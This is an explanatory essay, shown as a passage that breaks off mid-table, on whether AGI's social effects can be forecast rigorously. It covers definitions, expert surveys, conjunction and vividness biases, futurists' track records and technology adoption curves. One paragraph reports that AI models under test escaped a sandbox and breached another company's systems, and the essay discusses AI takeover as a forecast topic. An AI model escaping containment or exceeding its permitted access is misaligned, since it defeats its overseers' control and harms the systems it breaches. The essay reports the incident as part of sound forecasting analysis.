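# Can the societal effects of artificial general intelligence be forecast rigorously without science fiction?

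## What is being forecast, and what critics mean by science fiction

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. Forecasts of its effects on society cover jobs, economic growth, war, government and, at the most extreme, whether humanity survives. Critics often dismiss such forecasts as science fiction, and many forecasters respond by promising to leave fiction out. Whether they can do that and still produce a useful forecast depends on the methods they use instead: comparison with earlier technologies, extrapolation of trends, economic models, expert judgement, reasoning from known science, and written scenarios.

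People who have to plan cannot wait for the dispute to end. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and that its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he believes the company has reached AGI. In November, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts think superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability, may arrive as soon as 2027. Yet in July, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had called the idea that AI will end humanity or destroy half of American jobs "complete nonsense" and warned Washington against "science fiction", in an interview described in Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). A student who begins a four-year degree in 2026 will look for work in 2030, so a college choosing which courses to offer has to act on one of these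 views, even if only by carrying on as before.

### The terms

The definition of AGI above is close to the one in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). A chess program would not qualify, but a system would if it could keep a firm's books, draft its contracts and answer its customers as well as the staff do, and could do the same in most other trades.

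Others define AGI differently. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, cites Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who argued in 2023, together with Peter Norvig, that the language models of that time were already general because they did things nobody had directly trained them to do. A panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people selected for unusually accurate past forecasts) uses a much stricter definition. It requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert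 expects it in 2050. Brockman's date and the panel's are more than twenty years apart, partly because they define AGI differently. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that the term has no precise meaning and that its definitions mostly suit the finances of whoever offers them. Their criticism is a good reason to distrust a forecast that leaves AGI undefined, but it is much weaker against the panel's definition, because someone could check whether a system meets it.

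A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen, with a probability or range and a date, such as "there is a 5% chance that US unemployment exceeds 10% in June 2028". Official statistics will show whether it did. A *projection* is a claim about what follows if stated assumptions hold, and it leaves open how likely they are. An example is "if firms shed a tenth of their staff by 2028 and those people find no other work, unemployment will exceed 10%". Climate scientists rely heavily on this distinction. A figure for warming by 2100 depends on an assumed path of emissions and, as the World Bank notes, on social and technological developments that may never happen. According to *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a glossary from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a projection becomes a forecast when someone calls it "most likely".

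A *scenario* is a sequence of future events offered as one possibility among several, such as layoffs in 2027, then falling consumer spending, then mortgage defaults. The IPCC (2007) calls scenarios "alternative images without ascribed likelihoods", though it also expects them to be plausible and internally consistent. A *speculative narrative* is a story about the future whose author chose the steps without stating evidence or probabilities. The early *Terminator* films are an example. They give an exact date, August 29, 1997, on which their hostile AI, Skynet, becomes "a new order of intelligence", but no grounds for expecting this to happen.

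A forecaster might start on the unemployment question with a *reference class*, the set of past cases with which she compares the new one. If she uses the last 75 years of US unemployment, and the rate passed 10% in three of them, the *base rate*, or how often the outcome occurred in the reference class, is 4%. A colleague who thinks the arrival of AI is more like the arrival of electricity than like an ordinary year would choose a different class and get a different base rate. The first forecaster's *prior* is the probability she holds before seeing the evidence, which might be the same 4% if she hasn't yet read anything about AI. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. If she is well calibrated, about seventy of every hundred events to which she gives 70% should happen. One outcome alone cannot show whether she is well calibrated, which is a problem when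 the event can happen only once.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

People who agree on a definition of AGI can still mean different things by its arrival. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), separates three stages. A capability *exists* once some system has it, probably inside the company that built it. *Deployment* comes when the capability is part of widely used products or workflows. *Transformation* begins when the effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics are large enough to measure.

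GPT-6 Astra shows, on a small scale, that an AI ability can exist without being widely deployed. Fried reports that OpenAI first gave the model to a limited set of organisations and reserved its strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers. In September 2026, almost nobody could use those abilities.

A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment before 2045 may therefore both be right. The length of time between the stages is disputed. Sarma and colleagues contrast the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption, with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months. But the number of users measures deployment, and productivity gains are part of transformation, so ChatGPT's rapid adoption is little evidence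 of how soon output per worker will rise.

### One survey, two dates

The best-known estimates of when AGI will arrive differ by decades depending on how the target is defined. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI venues. Of these, 1,714 estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate question, answered by 774 respondents, was about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 50% in 2047 for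 every task and in 2116 for every occupation.

The RAND study explains the 69-year gap between the two dates by saying that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". This is a mistake, because both questions carried the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." As worded, both concern when the capability will exist. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people should also be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be close together.

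Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know its cause, but they suspect the framing of the questions. Before the question on full automation, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last. Thinking through particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have considered adoption when answering the occupation question, despite being told not to. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the same pattern in the 2016 round, when respondents answered a "logically similar" pair of questions and forecast full automation 122 years away.

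A smaller change of wording also affected the forecasts. Some respondents named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their answers put that date 17 years away. Others gave the probability for fixed years, and their answers put the 50% date 34 years away.

The 2116 date is not evidence that society will need seventy years to absorb AGI, because no one in the survey estimated that. The dates 2047 and 2116 answer different questions, so a planner who quotes only one has let the choice of question determine the forecast. This problem doesn't come from novels or films, and a forecaster who kept all fiction out of her work could still be wrong by decades if she didn't define precisely what she was forecasting.

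### Three complaints in one phrase

Critics who call a forecast "science fiction" may be objecting to where its idea came from, to its reliance on technology that nobody has built, or to its being written as a story. These may not be faults, and a test for one will not detect the others.

Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* objects to where the technology industry's ideas come from. According to Kirkus Reviews, Becker finds an "ideology of technological salvation" in the industry and traces its beginnings to science fiction. The essay *We need to escape the Gernsback Continuum* also blames outdated science fiction for limiting the industry's dreams. A forecast can be tested against this complaint by removing the novels and checking whether the remaining argument would persuade someone who had never read them. If it would, the origin of the idea does not count against it. Origins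 do matter when forecasters cite their agreement as evidence, because a hundred engineers who took the same expectation from the same few books are closer to one independent source than to a hundred.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made the complaint about unbuilt technology in 2019, writing that without more insight into the nature of intelligence, speculations about superintelligence "will remain in the realm of science fiction" and cannot guide policy. Wherever the idea of a technology came from, the complaint can be tested by asking whether known science permits the technology, what engineers would still have to build, and how fast they are progressing. The answers change with time. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) recounts that in November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the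 most famous open problem in mathematics. Engineers got that far without an agreed theory of intelligence. Mitchell's objection still has some force, because without such a theory it is hard to know what the next system will be able to do.

In February 2026, a forecast written as a story unsettled Wall Street. CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* takes the form of a memo from June 2028 that looks back on an economic collapse. In the memo, AI has displaced white-collar workers on a large scale, the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38%, and US unemployment stands at 10.2%. Its preface describes it as "a scenario, not a prediction", and Lichtenberg (2026) called it "financial fiction" in *Fortune*. Pierre Yared, acting chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, dismissed it as "science fiction" because it violates basic economic principles, according to GMT8 Press'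 *Official denial* (2026). That label suggests an objection to the memo's form, but Yared's objection was to its content. If he is right about the economics, the memo would be just as wrong written as a table of equations. A reader can test such a scenario by writing each step as a plain claim, asking what supports it, and asking how likely all the steps are together.

Huang's remarks to Axios combine different complaints. He warned against "stories", against restrictions based on scenarios that have not materialised, and against a future that is "just not true". Calling a future "just not true" is itself a forecast. The claim that AI will not destroy half of American jobs needs a date and a probability as much as the claim that it will.

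### Two ways of leaving fiction out

Leaving science fiction out of a forecast can mean refusing to treat fiction as evidence, so that nobody may cite Skynet as a reason to expect machines to turn on their makers. It can also mean refusing to consider any conclusion that resembles fiction, such as that machines will slip human control, however good the argument for it. People who do the second often claim to be doing the first. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. A forecaster who rejected everything that sounds like a film plot would have ruled out this incident, though the breach does not make the rest of the plot likely. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) discuss the same incident in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, where they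 tell readers to hold off buying "Terminator insurance" and judge the claims of an imminent AGI apocalypse spurious.

The artist and scholar Dejan Grba has made one of the broadest criticisms of AGI forecasting among those who see it as shaped by fiction. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) argues that fiction makes certain ideas attractive regardless of their validity and crowds out alternatives. It can supply metaphors for thought experiments, but no valid foresight, because its writers produce drama for popular consumption. Grba also argues that nobody has defined intelligence precisely enough to measure how close machines are to AGI, and that AGI would be a unique event, so forecasters have no precedents against which to calibrate. Neither of these arguments depends on science fiction. Grba concludes from them that most speculation about AI has no legitimate place in policy.

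The calibration argument is the strongest of these, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Grba draws. If nobody can calibrate a forecast that AGI will transform society, the same is true of a forecast that it won't, and governments still have to choose a policy. Forecasters can also build a track record on smaller events along the way, although being accurate about those may not make them accurate about the larger transformation.

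The opposing camp holds that resemblance to science fiction proves a forecast neither right nor wrong. *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the atomic bomb as an example. H. G. Wells described a nuclear weapon in a 1914 novel, and although he got the details wrong (his bomb burns for days), the general idea was right. In 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard urged President Roosevelt to build such a bomb before Germany did. Had Roosevelt known the idea only from Wells, he might have dismissed it.

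One well-chosen case shows that a conclusion resembling fiction can be true, but not how often this happens, since nobody in the exchange counts the imagined weapons that never became real. The same problem weakens a claim more favorable to science fiction. Sarma and colleagues credit the genre with predictive value because writers explored cyberspace and ubiquitous social media before either existed. Without a count of the predictions that failed, these examples give no base rate.

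Grba and the book's authors agree, then, that fiction is not evidence. Yudkowsky has long argued the same, though he holds some of the most dramatic expectations in the field. They still disagree about how to treat a dramatic conclusion that is supported by an argument. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, starts from a low prior: "Crazy things rarely happen", and extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Unlike a refusal to consider the conclusion, a low prior can rise with evidence. Williams accordingly grants that the dramatic forecasts might be right, and thinks the best sceptical arguments count against the forecast speed and scale of change, but not its direction.

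## How fiction and vivid stories affect estimates of the future

Stories can change forecasters' estimates even though few forecasters cite novels as evidence. Someone who has watched machines turn on people in a dozen films can easily picture a machine revolt, and may overestimate its likelihood as a result. Someone else may find the idea ridiculous because of the same films. Psychologists can study whether stories distort judgement. Counting writers' correct and incorrect predictions would answer the separate question of whether they foresee anything.

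### How a film comes to stand in for a real case

Yudkowsky set out the standard argument against reasoning from fiction in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He argues that writers choose events for drama because a story has to hold an audience. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who observed that films don't show humanity going extinct suddenly and without warning, though this may be much more probable than human heroes beating an army of robots in a war.

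Yudkowsky thinks viewers can't correct for this just by discounting the heroes and the last-minute rescue, because a plot also has to be specific. A forecaster can give one outcome 30% and another 20% and admit to not knowing about the rest, but a novelist has to choose one. The essay parodies a story written like a forecast, in which a man creeps through an alien ship carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. An author makes hundreds of these choices in a story, but readers group them under a short label such as "the *Terminator* scenario" and treat them as a single claim.

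A discussion that starts by naming a fictional future skips most of the evidence needed to single that future out. Yudkowsky measures this evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds of a claim. A future as detailed as the one in *The Matrix*, where machines keep people in capsules, might start at odds of one to 2<sup>100</sup>. Ninety-eight bits of evidence would raise the odds to one to four, enough to make it worth considering, and seven more would raise them to 32 to 1. In this illustration, nearly all the evidence goes into picking this future out from the others. Someone who starts by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has none of that evidence. Showing that it won't would also teach them almost nothing about AI, because a vast number of other futures would remain.

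People sometimes reason from *The Terminator* as if it had happened, even though they know it is fiction. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on August 29, 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the series. Yet when Yudkowsky asks people to suppose that someone builds a very smart AI, they object that this led to nuclear war in the film, as if citing a war that had happened on another planet. They are using the film as a reference class with a single, imaginary member. Yudkowsky admits to the same mistake. In an argument about whether brain implants would make people smarter, someone mentioned a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had implants and did not seem very capable. Yudkowsky replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realized that he was also treating a fictional character as evidence.

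Fiction still has some value under this argument. If Vinge wrote the character that way because he expected implants to do little, Yudkowsky would weigh his choice as the opinion of one informed person. But a reader can't tell whether Vinge was forecasting or just needed a weaker character.

The psychological evidence in Yudkowsky's essay is weaker than its logic. To show how much damage a two-hour film might do, the essay cites research in which glimpsing a single word strongly influenced people's probability estimates. Many well-known experiments of this kind have since failed to replicate. Better evidence comes from studies in which people read about or imagined a specific event and then estimated its probability.

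### When "too many steps" is a good objection

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call the logical rule behind those studies the conjunction rule: the probability that two things both happen cannot exceed the probability of either one. For example, every year with both mass layoffs and a stock market crash is also a year with mass layoffs. Each detail an author adds therefore lowers the probability of the whole story or leaves it unchanged. But a detail can make the story better match what a reader expects such events to look like, and people who judge by that match will then rate the longer story as more likely.

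How far the probability falls depends on how the steps are connected. Take a story with ten steps, each 80% likely. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten happen is

0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.11.

Now suppose that the steps share a cause. In the CitriniResearch memo about a collapse in 2028, the cause might be that AI really can do most office work cheaply. Give that a probability of 0.5. If it is true, each step is 98% likely; if it is false, each is 62% likely; and nothing else connects them. Taken alone, each step is still 80% likely, because 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.80. The chance of all ten, however, is

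0.5 × 0.98<sup>10</sup> + 0.5 × 0.62<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.41.

The story is now almost four times as likely, although each step on its own is no more likely than before. Each step that happens is evidence that the common cause is at work, which makes the remaining steps more likely. Once nine have happened, the tenth is about 97% likely.

One step in a story can also make another less likely. A story might require unemployment to reach 20% and governments to do nothing about it, but higher unemployment makes it harder for governments to do nothing. If a story has ten steps, each 80% likely, conflicts like this can push its probability far below the 11% it would have if the steps were independent. The conjunction rule guarantees only that the probability is no higher than 80%.

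A critic who says that a forecast has too many steps has to show that the steps are unconnected or work against each other, and that the conclusion needs all of them. The last condition matters because an outcome can often be reached in several ways. If five independent routes lead to the same outcome and each has an 11% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 44%. US unemployment could pass 10% even if the Citrini memo is wrong in nearly every detail. Likewise, the broad expectations of longer scenarios such as AI 2027 could prove correct even if many of the particular steps don't happen.

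Yudkowsky, who warned people about detailed stories, has also warned against the opposite error, which he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". Dividing the path to an outcome into enough stages can make almost any outcome look improbable. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave Trump about a 50% chance of surviving each, and arrived at 2%. Trump won the nomination. One result can't prove that 2% was too low, but the method was weak, because a candidate who has survived five stages has shown strengths that should raise the estimate for the sixth. Yudkowsky adds that people hesitate to call any stage nearly certain, and that they overlook routes that bypass a stage.

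Multiplying the numbers gives the correct probability if each one is the chance of a step happening given that all the earlier steps have happened. In the example with a common cause, those chances rise from 80% to 97%, and multiplying them gives 41%.

### What vivid stories do to estimates

Tversky and Kahneman tested professionals as well as students. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them analysts from industry, universities or research institutes. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations. Both groups thought their event very unlikely, but the typical estimate for the invasion and suspension together was more than three times as high as for the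 suspension alone.

No forecaster saw both versions, so none knowingly broke the conjunction rule. The mismatch shows that at least one group was wrong, but not which. Perhaps the mention of Poland made an unlikely event feel likely. Or it may have reminded people of a way relations could break down that the other group hadn't considered, in which case the estimate for the shorter question was too low. A story can both mislead forecasters and help them notice something they missed, and this experiment can't separate the two effects.

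In experiments published in 1978, the psychologist John Carroll tested whether imagining an event makes it seem more likely. Just before the 1976 US presidential election, he asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than those who had imagined a Ford victory did. The exercise probably didn't remind them of anything useful, since everyone already knew that either man could win, and imagining a result provides no evidence about how people will vote. Carroll found a similar effect when people imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team.

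Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) comes closest to what planners do. Tetlock asked specialists to estimate the probabilities of a complete set of possible futures for a country, such as Canada holding together or breaking up, and then to work through scenarios that led to the different outcomes. Exactly one of the futures had to happen, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%, but after the exercise they added up to more. For example, an expert might start with 50%, 30% and 20% for three futures, then think through a good story for each and raise them to 60%, 45% and 35%, which add up to 140%. Some of the increases might be improvements, but they can't all be. The experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better than those with one big theory, inflated their estimates the most because they were better at imagining how each future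 could come about.

In all these studies, people gave their estimates soon after reading or imagining a short account. It is reasonable to guess that a film someone saw ten years ago has a similar effect, but these studies didn't test it. The evidence applies more directly to a committee that spends an afternoon on a scenario of AI-driven collapse and then votes on how likely it is. Such a committee could guard against this effect with little effort by also working through the scenarios in which little happens, and then checking that the probabilities add up to 100%.

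### Counting the misses of science fiction writers

Isaac Asimov denied that he was good at predicting the future. According to the magazine Big Issue, he liked to cite his story "Everest", which predicted that nobody would climb the mountain and was published seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay had reached the top. Admirers of science fiction usually focus on its successful predictions. The reference article *Futures Imperfect* calls Robert Heinlein the genre's best forecaster because in 1949 he predicted the birth control pill, air traffic control, mobile phones, answering machines and a dozen other things that existed by 2000. This list can't show how accurate Heinlein was because it leaves out his failed predictions.

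In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to find out how well thoughtful people had predicted technology decades ahead. He wanted subjects whose fame did not rest on having been right, so he chose the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-20th century, Asimov, Heinlein and Arthur C. Clarke, and asked the consultancy Arb Research to score their predictions. Arb searched 475 files of their essays, books and interviews, about a third of their nonfiction. Its graders marked each prediction right, wrong or ambiguous (which included near misses), and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (not suggested by any existing trend). Karnofsky then looked at the predictions that reached at least 30 years ahead.

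The table leaves out the ambiguous cases, as Karnofsky does. The column on economy and culture is the total minus the predictions about technology alone.

| Writer | All predictions right | What technology could do | Technology's effects on economy or culture | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
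| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Heinlein has the best list of hits, but he ranks last among the forecasters and got only one difficult prediction right. He predicted both that medicine would have conquered the common cold and that people would probably still be looking for a cure, which guaranteed him one hit and one miss.

Asimov's successes are more impressive. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a manned expedition would be in the works. He also predicted that people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read passages from books. But the same set of predictions included ground vehicles travelling a foot or two above the road. Clarke, who had proposed communications satellites in 1945, predicted in 1964 that people would be able to reach their friends anywhere on Earth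 without knowing where they were. But in 1949 he had expected robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983.

Karnofsky concludes that the forecasting record is "fine", neither brilliant nor hopeless. The forecasts were casual remarks, with no probabilities and little reasoning. People who forecast AI today survey researchers, write long reports and train themselves in calibration, so he expects them to do better. He argues that even if they do only as well as Asimov, a forecast that AI will transform the world this century deserves serious attention.

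Arb took its predictions from what three novelists wrote as essayists, not from their fiction, so its record can't show whether novels and stories predict anything. It is still relevant to forecasts of AI's effects on society. All three writers did worse at predicting what technology would do to the economy or culture than at predicting what it would be able to do. Taken together, they were right about the effects 35% of the time and about the technology 51% of the time. Accuracy about technology is therefore a poor guarantee of accuracy about its effects, whether the effects were harder to foresee or the writers made bolder claims about them.

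### How the grading decides the score

The software engineer Dan Luu judged a different group much more harshly. Luu took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded those whose predictions were old and clear enough to check. Patrick Dixon, the best of them, was right 10% of the time, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Pessimists did no better in a quick informal check. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened a 1968 book by stating that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and later changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

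The gap between Luu's 3–10% and Arb's 32–47% may partly come from whose predictions were graded, but a good deal of it comes from how they were graded. For example, Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis put Kurzweil's accuracy at 86%, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". Luu checked the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited and found that four of the 59 gradable predictions were correct, or about 7%.

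Stuart Armstrong organised another check, in which several people graded Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019 on a scale from true to false. Of all the grades given, 12% were "true". Luu objects that graders could skip predictions, so this figure gives more weight to the predictions that more people graded. Luu instead averaged the grades for each prediction and found that only 3 of 105 (about 3%) came out as "true". Averaging has its own bias, because one or two dissenters can pull a prediction out of the top grade.

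Luu accuses Karnofsky of repeatedly rounding up. Karnofsky leaves out ambiguous cases, including near misses that Luu would count as wrong. If every ambiguous case counted as wrong, Asimov's score would fall from 44% to 35% and Clarke's from 47% to 40%. Luu also found statements marked right that could hardly have been wrong. One said that society "may well" use the computer's ability to foster creativity to the fullest, and another was a string of questions about what computers might do to professional sport. Difficulty ratings are also open to dispute. Arb first rated Clarke's prediction about reaching friends anywhere as difficult, then downgraded it, and Karnofsky disagreed with the change.

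Luu is mostly right on these points, and Arb's percentages are best treated as upper estimates. But under Luu's rules, a prediction that comes true ten years late is wrong. That is fair if someone had to bet on the date, but a school system deciding whether to teach children to use computers would have found such a prediction useful. Luu replies that people should get credit for boldness only if their bold predictions come true, and Kurzweil's correct predictions were not the bold ones. They included the continued absence of a giant economic collapse and the widespread use of cochlear implants, which were already spreading.

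A high hit rate can be just as misleading, because it means little unless we know how surprising the predictions were at the time. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning 23 of 23 public bets but, as Luu points out, he mostly waits for someone to make an extreme claim and bets against it. This is a good way to be right and a useful check on people who exaggerate, but it would never predict a great change until the change was about to happen.

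Luu also looked for what accurate predictors had in common. The engineer Steve Yegge scored about 50% on predictions from 2004, most of them five to ten years ahead, and Microsoft's leaders described the future of the internet well in internal memos from the 1990s. Luu attributes their success to detailed knowledge of their subject, and says the futurists instead applied one or two big ideas to everything. The explanation is plausible but weakly supported, because Luu picked these people from memory as examples of success and says this could bias the comparison. Expertise did not prevent Microsoft's Steve Ballmer from saying there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

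### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

Professional forecasters with time and staff were not clearly more accurate than the novelists. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which drew on five years of work at Kahn's research organisation, the Hudson Institute. It listed one hundred technical innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Albright (2002) evaluated these forecasts in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, eight people with backgrounds in science and industry independently graded each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better, and about 45% passed.

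The highest grades went to cheap worldwide communication, pervasive use of computers in business, direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and many uses of lasers. Human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap ballistic missile defence received the lowest.

That 45% looks similar to Asimov's and Clarke's scores, but we can't conclude from this that five years of research added nothing to a novelist's hunches. As Muehlhauser notes, there is no way to tell how hard the list was, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely each item was. Arb also graded by different rules.

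The evidence that these forecasters were overconfident is clearer. Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each item a responsible person could be found who thought it very likely, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. That wording is ambiguous, but they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is odds of five to one, or 83%, so Muehlhauser infers that they gave the items on the main list a higher probability. If they gave each one 90% and 45% came true, their average Brier score (the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, where lower is better) was about 0.45. Someone who knew nothing and always said 50% would have scored 0.25. Karnofsky sees the same pattern in other old forecasts, where people are right on 40–50% of interesting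 predictions but sound far surer.

Accuracy also varied by subject. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, and fewer than half in every other field. He attributes the difference to the steady improvement and falling cost of computing and communication technologies, trends that were already visible in 1967. The economist John Kay describes a similar split in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He argues that someone who projected the pace of 1966 forward would have expected too much change in materials, transport, drugs and ways of living, and too little in electronics. Kay adds that some innovations never spread because people did not want them, such as automated grocery stores, which were technically feasible in 1998.

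AI belongs to the field in which Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were most accurate, which lends modest support to forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do, but much less to forecasts of their social effects. The prediction of "pervasive business use of computers" was correct, but it did not specify which jobs would disappear, who would get rich or how people would spend their evenings.

### Whether an appearance in fiction counts for anything

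Sarma and colleagues write in their RAND study that science fiction has "demonstrated predictive value for discontinuous change", meaning breaks from trend that extrapolation would miss. They also suggest that stories help decision-makers develop intuition for possibilities that are hard to capture in quantitative models. The evidence for these two claims differs.

The claim about prediction rests on a few successes, such as cyberspace. Clarke's list of things that people had long imagined, reproduced in Rule Forty Two's *Welcome to the Future*, gives a better idea of the failures. It includes flying machines, submarines, spaceships and telephones, but also immortality, invisibility, levitation, teleportation and communication with the dead. The same post contrasts these with X-rays, which nobody had imagined before their discovery. X-rays were a sharp break from trend, and so was the birth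 control pill. According to *Futures Imperfect*, every science fiction writer but Heinlein missed the pill and the social changes it brought. A few successes and failures can't settle the matter, but fiction is supposed to do well at predicting this kind of change.

A technology's appearance in fiction is evidence that it will arrive only if a larger share of the technologies that arrive appeared in fiction first than of those that never do. Suppose 90% of successful technologies appeared in stories first. If 90% of the failures did too, an appearance in a story shouldn't change the estimate. If only 45% of the failures did, it doubles the odds. Nobody has measured either number. Writers have imagined so much that the two are probably close, which supports the claim in *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?* that science fiction authors are neither prophets nor "anti-prophets". Lowering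 an estimate of an AI takeover because it has appeared in films is the same mistake as raising it for that reason.

The claim about intuition holds up better. The forecasters in Istanbul may well have needed someone to mention Poland. Likewise, a planner who reads the Citrini memo may realise for the first time that well-paid people who lose their jobs could default on their mortgages, which is worth knowing even if the memo's crash never comes. But she is badly placed to judge how likely the crash is after reading the memo, and would do better to ask a colleague who knows the mortgage market and has not read it.

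## Forecasting from the history of earlier technologies

Forecasters who want to avoid fiction often start with history. They choose a reference class of earlier technologies, measure how quickly they spread, and assume that AI will spread at about the same rate. Electricity and computers are the usual choices because they are general-purpose technologies, which almost every industry can use. Anyone can check the historical record, which they can't do with an imagined future. But the forecast depends mostly on which earlier technologies the forecaster decides AI resembles.

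### The adoption curve

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer people are left to adopt them. A graph of the share of users over time therefore looks like a stretched S. The standard formula for this curve is the logistic function:

A(t) = K / (1 + e<sup>−r(t − m)</sup>)

Here A(t) is the share of users in year t, K is the share at which adoption levels off, m is the year in which adoption reaches half of K, and r sets the speed of adoption. If everyone eventually adopts, K is 100%, and the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same factor every year. That ratio rises from 1/9 at 10% adoption to 9 at 90%, an 81-fold increase. If the increase takes T years, r is ln 81 / T, or about 4.4 / T.

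According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), electrification took 40 years and computerization took 20. The table shows what each precedent implies for AI if these are the times adoption took to rise from 10% to 90%, and if 10% of firms make serious use of AI in 2026. It also includes a ten-year curve for comparison.

| Year | As fast as electrification (40 years) | As fast as computing (20 years) | Twice as fast as computing (10 years) |
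|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2030 | 15% | 21% | 39% |
| 2036 | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| 2046 | 50% | 90% | over 99% |

Forecasts for 2036 based on two respectable precedents differ by a factor of two. Early data also give little help in choosing the ceiling K. At 5% adoption, the growth rate has fallen by 5% from its initial value if the curve will level off at 100%, and by 17% if it will level off at 30%. Survey errors can easily hide that difference, so a forecaster who fits a curve this early is mostly guessing the ceiling.

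Even a correct adoption curve would not show when a technology makes people richer. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the productivity gains from steam came only after 1830 (as described in IMF 2025). Until then, the industries that used steam were too small to affect the whole economy much. If such industries make up 5% of an economy and double their output, the whole economy grows by only 5%.

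### The case for treating AI as normal technology

The fullest forecast built on this kind of history is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform society over decades, about as much as electricity or the internet did. They reject the common approach of starting with a superintelligent machine and asking what it would do, because they consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent.

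They divide the path from a laboratory to the economy into stages. The table follows slides with the same title that Narayanan prepared for a talk.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
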